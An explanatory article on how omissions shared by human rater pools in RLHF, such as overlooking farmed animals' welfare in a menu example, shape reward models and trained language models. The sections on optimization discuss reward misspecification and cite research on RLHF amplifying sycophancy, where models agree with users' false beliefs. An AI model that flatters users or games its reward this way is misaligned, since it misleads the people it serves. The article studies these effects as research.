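# How shared blind spots in human rater pools become blind spots in trained models

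## What do human raters do, and what is a shared blind spot?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, and it keeps whatever harmful or slanted habits it learned from the text. To fix both problems, developers pay people to compare answers, then adjust the model towards the kind of answer those people chose. These people are called raters (some papers call them annotators or labelers), and all the raters who contributed to one dataset make up its rater pool.

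A model can learn from a rater's comparison only what the rater took into account. If nearly every rater in a pool overlooks the same consideration, their errors point the same way, and the pool has a shared blind spot. Raters are most likely to overlook the interests of people, animals and future beings who are affected by a model's behaviour but aren't raters themselves.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

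Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a cheap menu for a wedding with 80 guests. To collect preference data, the developer has the model write two answers. Menu A is fried chicken from the cheapest wholesaler, potato salad and a sheet cake. Menu B, which costs a little more per head, is a lentil curry with a smaller dish of chicken from a farm that treats its birds better. A rater chooses A because it suits the budget and sounds more festive.

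The training data keeps little more than which of two answers the rater chose. Early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave raters an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But the developers reduced each rating to A or B before training on it, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This leaves out the rater's reasons, and the instructions seldom supply them. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), annotation protocols tend to underspecify what makes an answer good, on the assumption that a model trained on the judgments will pick up the criteria implicitly. A preference for A also doesn't show that A was good, only that the rater thought it was better than B.

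When several raters judge the same pair of answers, the developer must combine their verdicts, which is called aggregation. A majority vote is common; the alternative is to keep the share of raters who chose each answer. When raters rank three or more answers, the choice of rule can decide the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three standard voting rules pick three different winners. The paper also points out that a developer who pools everyone's comparisons in one dataset is still aggregating, only less openly. No aggregation rule can recover a consideration that none of the raters' verdicts reflects.

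Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model with its normal output replaced by a single number, r, for how good an answer is. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 in favor of an answer gives it about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made, by reducing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and the reward model learns almost nothing from a feature that both answers share.

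In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert derives the ideal end point of this process, where the odds of writing menu A rather than menu B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the two menus earn the same reward (r_A = r_B), the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same as the starting model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

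RLHF is now one part of training. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and AI graders make many of the comparisons that people used to make. But a wedding menu can't be checked the way an equation can, so training on requests like this one still depends on the preferences of a person or an AI grader.

### Who the menu affects

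The rater judged the menu from the point of view of the couple who asked for it. But the menu affects others too, including guests with a nut allergy or a religious diet, the kitchen staff, workers at the farm and the slaughterhouse, people who live downwind of the chicken sheds, and the chickens. It will also affect the people, many of them not yet born, who will live with the emissions. *The Effectiveness of Carbon Labels* (Schulze-Tilling, 2025) cites estimates that food accounts for 26–34% of global greenhouse gas emissions. One wedding adds almost nothing to that, but a popular model gives advice about food many times.

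Conitzer and colleagues define the stakeholders of an AI system as everyone it will affect, and say that training would ideally take all stakeholders' preferences into account. They add in a footnote that small children and non-human animals might need dedicated representatives.

If no rater thinks of the chickens, the effect on the model depends on the pair of menus. If both use the same cheap chicken, the comparison carries no information about it, and the model goes on treating chickens as it did after pre-training. If the menus differ, as A and B do, the result is worse. Raters pick A for its price, but the reward model receives only the texts, not the raters' motive, and it may reward anything that tends to distinguish winners from losers, including the cheap chicken. In this way, raters who weren't expressing any view about animals can push a model against them.

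### Three reasons for leaving an interest out

A pool of raters might fail to account for the chickens because nobody thinks of them. The raters might also think of them but give them little weight, or they might be willing to care but not know the relevant facts, such as how the cheapest wholesaler's birds live.

Raters plausibly miss some things through inattention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often have no ready-made preference to report. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, they form one on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read and found that they tend to skip the latter part of an answer, so a closing line about animal welfare may go unread.

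If inattention is the cause, it should help to add a reminder to the instructions, give raters a checklist, or assign a rater to look for what others missed. If the cause is ignorance, the developer needs to give raters the facts or find raters who already know them. Neither remedy works when raters give the consideration low weight. A rater who has thought about the birds, knows how they live and still prefers the cheaper menu has made a value judgment. To get a different result, the developer must change whose judgments count, change how it combines them, or set the weight by rule.

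The best evidence that ignorance and inattention are separate causes comes from Schulze-Tilling's experiments on carbon labels for student canteen meals in Bonn. In the largest, covering more than 125,000 purchases over seven weeks, labels cut emissions by about 4%. To find out why, Schulze-Tilling ran a further experiment with 444 participants, recording how far each person had under- or overestimated a meal's footprint before seeing the label. One condition drew attention to emissions without giving any figures. People who had underestimated a meal's emissions reacted more strongly, so ignorance played some part. But much of the reaction to high-emission meals was unrelated to earlier misjudgments, and attention explained the larger share.

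Imai, Pace and colleagues (2024) found a compatible result in *Correcting Consumer Misperceptions about CO2 Emissions*. People badly misjudged the carbon impact of what they consumed and clearly wanted to reduce it, yet correcting their beliefs did not change their consumption. The proportions may well differ for raters judging a text, since this study looked at diners choosing their own lunch. Still, a developer who gives raters a fact sheet without first checking whether ignorance is the problem could easily be wasting the effort.

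Ratings alone are not enough to tell which cause is at work. Suppose a rater marks a menu down by a × w × h, where a is 1 if the rater thinks of the chickens and 0 otherwise, w is the weight the rater gives to their suffering, and h is how much suffering the rater believes the menu causes. If any of the three is zero, the penalty is zero, so a rater who forgot the chickens, one who doesn't care about them and one who believes they don't suffer all click A. Penalties above zero are ambiguous too. If two raters both think of the chickens, a weight of 5 with a believed suffering of 0.2 gives the same penalty as a weight of 0.2 with a believed suffering of 5.

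Economists have long known about this problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observed that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and urged researchers to measure expectations directly. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, makes the stricter claim that ordinary choice data cannot reveal beliefs unless the analyst assumes that the value people put on an outcome does not depend on which state of the world is true.

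Real preference data shows the same ambiguity. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors and inconsistencies carried much less weight in raters' overall scores than one would hope. The raters may have missed the errors, lacked the knowledge to spot them, or not minded. Counting topics does little to resolve this. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labelled 6,501 items from an early Anthropic dataset by the human value each expressed. Information seeking was the most common, at 37%, and a category combining justice, human rights and animal rights was the least common, at 3%. That could be because users rarely raised such matters, in which case the figure is little evidence of what raters did when users raised them.

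Checks for careless rating don't detect shared blind spots. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether raters give the same verdict on the same item at different times or under different wordings. These tests do catch noise, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who never thinks of the chickens is consistent, so the tests don't catch the omission.

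Asking raters what they care about works less well than it should. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features the ratings rewarded. Written comments were more informative. The canteen design is probably a better model. Researchers would remind some raters of the absent party, give others both the reminder and the facts, give the rest neither, and compare the ratings. A change after the reminder alone would suggest inattention, a change only with the facts would suggest ignorance, and no change would suggest that raters give the absent party little weight.

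### What the raters are for

Low weight is harder to classify because it is not obviously an error. A pool that knowingly puts the couple's budget ahead of the chickens may have a blind spot, or it may just disagree with animal advocates. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide by distinguishing three roles that raters can play, each with a different standard for what counts as a blind spot.

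In the role of *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, raters who overlook the chickens have a blind spot only if the designers would have thought of the chickens. If the designers would have overlooked them too, the raters did their job, and the omission belongs to the designers. Coyne therefore considers worries about the pool's diversity misplaced when raters have this role.

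When raters serve as *evidence*, they supply information that the designers lack. That information may concern a fact, such as whether a menu is safe for someone with a nut allergy. An omission is then a mistake about the world, however many raters share it. Coyne argues that the pool here needs variety more than proportional representation, because often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Raters may instead be evidence of what a community thinks. In that case, a pool that ignores chickens has a blind spot only if the community does not ignore them; otherwise, the pool represents the community's view accurately.

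In the role of *authority*, raters resemble a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers because the raters are a random or representative sample of the population, not because the choices are correct. A blind spot here is first of all a gap in who is represented. If raters simply give a consideration little weight, that looks like a legitimate decision, at least if they had the case for the other side in front of them. It is harder to call their decision legitimate if the question never occurred to them.

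Rating instructions often don't specify what role the rater should take. The InstructGPT raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater given this instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, personal conviction or community standards. The instruction also leaves unclear who should not be harmed, and a rater judging a wedding menu has little reason to ask.

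Coyne advises splitting the task up and picking a role for the raters in each part. Whether a dish contains nuts is a matter for evidence. How much a chicken's life should count against a couple's budget looks like a question on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no agreed standard settles. For such questions, Coyne allows extension or authority and rules out evidence. Someone who believes there are moral facts about animals would object, and would want the raters best placed to discover them. Coyne grants that the choice of role is in effect metaethical, meaning that it depends on what kind of thing a moral judgment is. But neither of the two permitted roles gives the chickens a say, because the designers and any random sample of the public are all human.

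## Why do more raters from the same pool not correct a shared omission?

If the raters missed the chickens, hiring more raters from the same pool won't correct the omission. The new raters share the blind spot, so the error doesn't cancel in the average, however many the developer adds. More raters do help with many other kinds of error. One rater misreads the budget, another is tired, and a third clicks the wrong button, and because these slips are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

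### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose each rater scores how much better menu A is than menu B, and each score contains an error with variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors. To get the error variance of the average of n raters, add up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divide by n²:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Hiring more raters shrinks the second term, (1 − r)s²/n, but does not change the first, rs². With s² = 1 and r = 0.2, the error variance is 0.28 for ten raters and 0.2008 for a thousand. If the errors were independent, the variances would be 0.1 and 0.001. Adding the 990 raters therefore removes only about 28% of the error variance, compared with 99% if the errors were independent.

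By the same arithmetic, a pool of n raters is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent raters and a thousand to just under 5, which is the limit (1/r) for a pool of any size. Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

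Each rater's error can be split into a private part and a part shared by the whole pool. The shared part is zero when the two answers treat animals the same way and large when they don't, and this variation from pair to pair produces r. On any single pair, the shared part is a fixed bias, so averaging a million raters removes the private parts but doesn't reduce the bias.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that ten human annotators judging how two short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators. This implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Panels of nine AI models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a panel has missed nothing. On one dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with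 about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The human figure is probably too optimistic for shared errors, because Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 annotators as the truth. An error that most of them made therefore counts as the right answer.

### Juries that share their evidence

A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 supports the hope that a crowd will outvote its members' mistakes. It applies to a group choosing by majority between a right option and a wrong one. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members err independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

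The theorem presupposes a correct answer, so it applies to raters who serve as evidence, in Coyne's sense, but not to those who serve as authority. Even when raters serve as evidence, the independence assumption is hard to defend. Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because the same things shape their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. Raters in one pool read the same two texts under the same instructions, often have similar upbringings, and may work under the same time pressure.

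Some later theorists built such dependence into the model by adding an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that kind of influence into ordinary correlation. In a rater pool, the leader could be a worked example in the instructions. If each rater follows the example with probability q and otherwise judges alone, with the same accuracy as the example, the correlation between any two raters is q². If raters follow it 45% of the time, r is about 0.2.

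According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews Ladha's 1992 work, strong positive correlation between members' errors can keep a majority's chance of being right from approaching certainty as the group grows. Weak correlation does less damage, and negative correlation between groups can help, because one group's errors offset another's.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Earlier models had mostly kept Condorcet's conclusion that the chance approaches certainty, though more slowly, so long as the votes were not too highly correlated. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, competent jurors who all see that evidence will tend to draw the same wrong conclusion,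 and adding jurors brings no new evidence. Similarly, if the texts that raters see point the right way on 90% of pairs, a very large pool gets 90% right, and doubling its size doesn't improve that.

When raters miss a harm through ignorance, the evidence itself is misleading. If a menu names the cheapest wholesaler but doesn't mention how its birds live, even a perfect reader of the text would miss the harm. When they miss it through inattention, the facts may be on the page, but too few raters use them. The typical rater is then wrong more often than right on that pair, and Condorcet's theorem implies that the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be wrong.

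### A worked omission

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. A has the better tone, which every rater notices and which adds 0.5 to its score on the reward scale. A also recommends something that harms animals, which subtracts 2 for any rater who notices it. Suppose also that the harm should count, so B is the better answer.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who misses the harm sees a difference of +0.5 and chooses A 62% of the time. A rater who sees it works with 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and chooses A 18% of the time. If a share q of the pool notices, A wins with probability

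0.62(1 − q) + 0.18q

A's win rate falls to 50% when about 28% of raters notice the harm (q ≈ 0.28). If only 5% notice, A still wins 60% of the time.

| Raters who notice the harm | Choices that go to A | Reward difference learned (A minus B) | Chance that most of 101 raters choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | +0.50 | 99% |
| 5% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 28% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.40 | 2% |
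| 100% | 18% | −1.50 | under 0.1% |

The reward model has to fit the mixed percentage. When 5% of raters notice the harm, it learns a difference of +0.41, so a harm that lowers A's score by two points for those raters lowers A's reward by less than a tenth of a point. When each pair has only one rater, the reward model does much the same averaging, because it must fit many similar pairs at once.

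The last column shows the effect of a bigger pool. When each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, A wins a majority of 11 raters 75% of the time and a majority of 101 raters 98% of the time. The same arithmetic favors larger juries in Condorcet's theorem, but here it makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A developer who keeps the vote shares instead of the majority verdict does only slightly better. The 5% who noticed raise B's share from 38% to 40%, and nothing in the data links that increase to animals.

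The raters in this example judge independently, but the pool still misses the omission because each rater is unlikely to notice it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws the same distinction when discussing whether stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. A persistent shift in one direction remains even if the raters are independent, while correlation between raters is a separate problem that shrinks the effective sample. The paper proposes an audit to test its hypothesis about stress but doesn't provide evidence for it. The statistical point holds for any cause of a shift.

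A few raters who feel strongly can do little to make up for the many who miss the harm, because each rater has one vote regardless of how strongly they feel. Even if the harm is so grave that anyone who notices it always rejects A, about 20% of the pool must notice it before the votes split evenly. The appeal of A's tone matters more. With the harm back at −2, raising the value of the tone from +0.5 to +1 raises the share who must notice from 28% to 50%. An omission is therefore most dangerous when the harmful answer is also the most appealing one.

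The numbers are invented, and real raters don't divide neatly into those who notice and those who don't. But whatever the other numbers are, recruiting more people with the same chance of noticing doesn't change q. Recruiting different people might raise it, though some biases are common to people in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists egocentric bias, risk aversion and myopia among the documented human biases that could influence raters. Even a representative sample of living adults could be short-sighted about people who will be born in 2150. The paper also mentions modeling the bias explicitly and correcting for it. This needs no new raters, but someone must first know the bias is there.

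### What optimization adds

A reward difference of +0.41 is a mild preference for answer A, and a model that merely copied the raters would give A 60% of the time. RLHF can strengthen that preference. By Lambert's formula, it multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β), where β is the drift penalty. If the starting model is evenly split, it ends up writing A 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

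*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the developer maximizes reward with no penalty, the model gives that answer every time, and its output never reflects the preference of the other 49%. This happens even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. So a minority who noticed the animals can lose influence twice, first when the reward model averages their ratings with everyone else's and again when training amplifies the average.

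Optimization can also lead a model to outputs beyond any the raters compared. The raters saw only two menus, but a model in training tries many more. Some of those will be even cheaper and more festive, while harming the birds in ways no rater saw. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes where this kind of optimization leads.

In one model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The model's first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles to a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its floor.

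The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the machine has settled at its best state while an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without reducing the objective. Using those resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes would then raise the objective, so the machine had not reached its best state. The argument holds even if lowering the omitted attribute is not one of the machine's goals.

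Their illustration is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares may add up to no more than 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and each value can fall as low as zero, the machine drives diversity and well-being to zero and raises the other two to √50, about 7.1 each. Total utility is then 14.1.

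An incomplete objective can also raise utility before lowering it. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the full budget and gives a total utility of 16. If it gradually raises the first two together and lowers the other two together, it passes through the ideal point of 5 each. Utility climbs from 16 to 20, then falls to 14.1, below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot has the same general shape, with early gains followed by a decline. A developer who checks the results early would see the incomplete objective working well.

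The first theorem doesn't by itself establish harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted attribute might matter very little. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely, because the tenth unit of revenue adds less utility than the first, while losing the last unit of well-being takes away a lot.

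When an omission affects an absent party, whether it causes a loss depends on whose utility is counted. The designers in the example care about community well-being but failed to write it down. Raters who give chickens no weight, however, lose nothing they value when the chickens' welfare falls to its minimum. The theorem still predicts that outcome, but calling it a loss requires a standard that counts the chickens' welfare.

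Experiments with small simulated agents support the general worry but also show its limits. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards. One agent set pandemic restrictions under a reward that covered health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger versions imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection, and did well on the reward they were given but worse on the true reward, which included political cost. Another agent dosed insulin under a reward that ignored the cost of treatment, and its true reward also fell. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to lower true reward, four of them with a sudden drop as the agent became more capable.

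The other four did no such damage. In one, a video-game agent earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the researchers' real measure was the game score. Better agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points. The score rose even though the reward did not include it, because it increased with survival, which the reward did include.

### How far this carries over to language models

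Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof depends on every attribute drawing on the same limited resources, so that cutting one always frees something for another. Some requests to a chatbot meet this condition. For example, better chicken costs more, and the couple's budget is fixed. But many requests don't meet it. A line reminding the hosts to ask about nut allergies takes a few words and no money, so a model gains almost nothing by dropping it.

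Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a result that fits language models more closely. Pick any behaviour, such as suggesting a dish that is better for chickens, and let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for answers that don't. Training to the ideal end point changes how often the behaviour occurs by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

Here r again means the reward, not a correlation, and the covariance and the average are both computed over the starting model's answers. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty, but the formula above keeps β's earlier meaning. If the behaviour is unrelated to this reward term, the covariance is zero and the behaviour's frequency stays the same.

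Suppose the starting model includes a dish that is better for chickens in 20% of its menus, and β = 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that all menus with such a dish earn one reward and all menus without it earn another. If the two rewards are equal, the share of menus with such a dish stays at 20%. If the dish costs more and lowers the reward by 0.5, the share falls to 8%. If the dish is a cheaper lentil curry and raises the reward by 0.5, the share rises to 40%. The raters gave no thought to chickens in any of these cases, but they helped chickens in the last one, much as the video-game agent raised a score that its reward left out.

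Training therefore suppresses an omitted interest where serving it competes with something the raters reward, and elsewhere mostly preserves what the model learned in pre-training. The two can compete even without a real trade-off, because the covariance depends on what tends to appear together in the starting model's answers. If the model usually brings up animal welfare in a preachy paragraph, and raters dislike being preached at, training will suppress the welfare point along with the preaching, though it might have kept the same point made in a short, friendly sentence.

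How much training changes a behaviour also depends on how often the starting model shows it. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting frequency p, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the behaviour. A penalty of 0.5 in reward cut the dish from 20% of menus to 8%, but the same penalty applied to something the model does 99% of the time reduces it only to 97%. A model that raises a concern almost every time after pre-training can therefore continue to do so despite moderate neglect from raters. Training also does little to increase how often a model raises a concern it almost never mentions, unless the reward for raising it is large.

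Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of these shifts on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

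That is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction in which a model moves, but it is less direct evidence about omissions. Raters who favour agreement reward something they can see, whereas raters who overlook the chickens favour cheap meat only by accident, because they prefer the price or tone. The same test would work on menus, with 64 that spare animals and 64 that don't, matched for cost and style in one set and unmatched in another. A gap only in the unmatched set would suggest that concern for animals was losing out to price or tone, and a gap in both would suggest that the reward model penalizes that concern itself.

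As optimization gets stronger and β shrinks, e^(r/β) gives increasing weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. A behaviour that earns less on average can therefore spread if a handful of answers that show it score exceptionally well, and one that earns more on average can become rarer. An average reward gap measured on ordinary answers reliably predicts which behaviours will spread only when optimization is gentle.

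The penalty on drift weakens the effect of an omission but doesn't eliminate it. With β above zero and finite rewards, training never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so the literal conclusion of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't hold. But the probability can fall close to zero when the penalty is weak. In the example where the better dish loses 0.5 in reward, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts its frequency from 8% to under 0.2%.

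A strong penalty also has a drawback. Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty passes the starting model's biases on to the trained model. If pre-training left a model treating chickens purely as ingredients, staying close to that model preserves the tendency.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm disappears if the machine must hold every unmentioned attribute at its initial level while it pursues its incomplete objective. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to achieve when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown. The drift penalty in RLHF is at best a crude substitute, because it measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, not what the answers do. Shifting from one menu to another incurs the same penalty whether the two differ in the garnish or in how 40 chickens lived.

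## Who are the raters, and who decides what they are shown?

Whether raters notice a harm depends partly on who is in the pool and partly on what the developer shows them: the users' requests, the instructions and the answers to choose from.

### The pools on record

Most of what outsiders know about the raters behind commercial chatbots dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the people whose choices shaped InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early raters. The table compares both pools with a newer one from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), recruited for Community Alignment, a public research dataset from Meta.

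| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Anthropic's early raters | Community Alignment (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | 115 general workers and 28 "select" ones | 3,603 |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | United States | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% of select workers | 42% (United States) to 74% (India) |
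| University degree | 89% | 71% of select workers | 74–82%, depending on the country |
| Language | Over 96% English | English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Recruited through | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork | A data-labelling company |
| Selected by | Agreement with researchers, among other tests | Spot checks of their writing | Attention tests and audits of their written reasons |

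The InstructGPT percentages are based on very few survey responses, and more than half the team didn't respond. The nationality figures are consistent with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so an oversight they shared could run through most of the dataset. The researchers also tried workers from outside the United States, but judged the quality of their work considerably lower and built the pool from Americans. They based that judgment on spot checks, not a systematic study.

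Developers already knew that their pools were narrow. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, and reported that its own raters were more likely to be White and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) found too many raters aged 25 to 34 in its pool and attributed this to how it had recruited them.

Recruiting a broader pool was hard even for researchers who tried to. Zhang and colleagues wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. People over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call. The Indian raters were 69% male. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Everyone also needed some English, because the instructions were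 in English and the company's auditors had to read the raters' explanations. A poultry worker who spoke only Hindi could not have joined, even if she knew a lot about how cheap chickens live.

### What developers disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses ten questions to review the public documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. The companies mostly explain how raters compare answers. They disclose much less about who the raters are and how the companies train them and choose the prompts.

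Chalkidis found no information about the backgrounds, recruitment or screening of the raters for GPT-4 and its successors, or about where the prompts came from. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing between answers and trying to make the model fail. Chalkidis reports no headcount, country or age for these workers. Google's report on the first Gemini models mentions considering gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these included collecting preferences. Chalkidis also found no figure for how much preference data Google gathered.

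*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque choice of raters can amplify bias in the trained model. It also says that major developers virtually stopped reporting on their raters after 2022, which by this comparison is like publishing poll results without describing the sample. The paper takes that claim from Chalkidis, so the two sources rest on a single audit.

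Research teams have shown that it is feasible to disclose details about raters and their ratings. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, reports 599 raters living in more than 20 countries. The researchers recruited them through the platform Prolific, paid them £10 an hour and limited each to one batch of six items so that no small group could dominate. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, at first included only the average of five raters' scores, but its makers later released the individual scores.

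Without such details, nobody outside a company can tell whether its current raters have a particular blind spot. The 2022 pools show what raters were like when chatbots became popular, but they are weak evidence about today's raters.

### Hiring people who agree with the developer

Developers commonly screen raters by checking whether they agree with one another and with experts, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Some also promote the best performers to "super raters", as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. This screening catches people who click at random, but it can also remove people who noticed something the developer missed.

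Suppose a developer tests candidates on 40 pairs of answers and hires those who match the researchers' choices on at least 30. In 8 of the pairs, the researchers overlooked that one answer harms animals. Candidates who also overlook this have an 80% chance of matching the researchers on each pair, which gives them an 84% chance of passing. Candidates who notice the harm have the same 80% chance on each of the other 32 pairs but only a 20% chance on each of those 8, which gives them an 18% chance of passing. If 20% of the candidates notice the harm, only about 5% of those hired do.

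If the researchers had noticed the harm themselves, the same test would have raised the share from 20% to 54%. Screening for agreement therefore favors raters who notice and miss the same things as the researchers. The size of the effect depends on how many test items involve the harm. With 2 such pairs instead of 8, the share falls only from 20% to 17%. Real screening tests probably contain few items where animal welfare affects the answer, so they may remove few people who care about it. The effect should be larger for subjects that make up much of the test, such as the offensive and sensitive content that OpenAI used to screen InstructGPT's raters.

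OpenAI's data gives some reason to doubt that screening made its rater pool more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. One screening question may have made the pool more varied, since it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, and the researchers wanted a team that covered many. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of whether raters share a specific blind spot, because two raters who both miss the same omission may still disagree about the tone.

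Another of their experiments suggests that much of the similarity comes from recruitment. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the fifth group and 72.4% of those made by the raters they were trained on. Replacing some of the raters with others from the same companies would probably have changed the reward model little.

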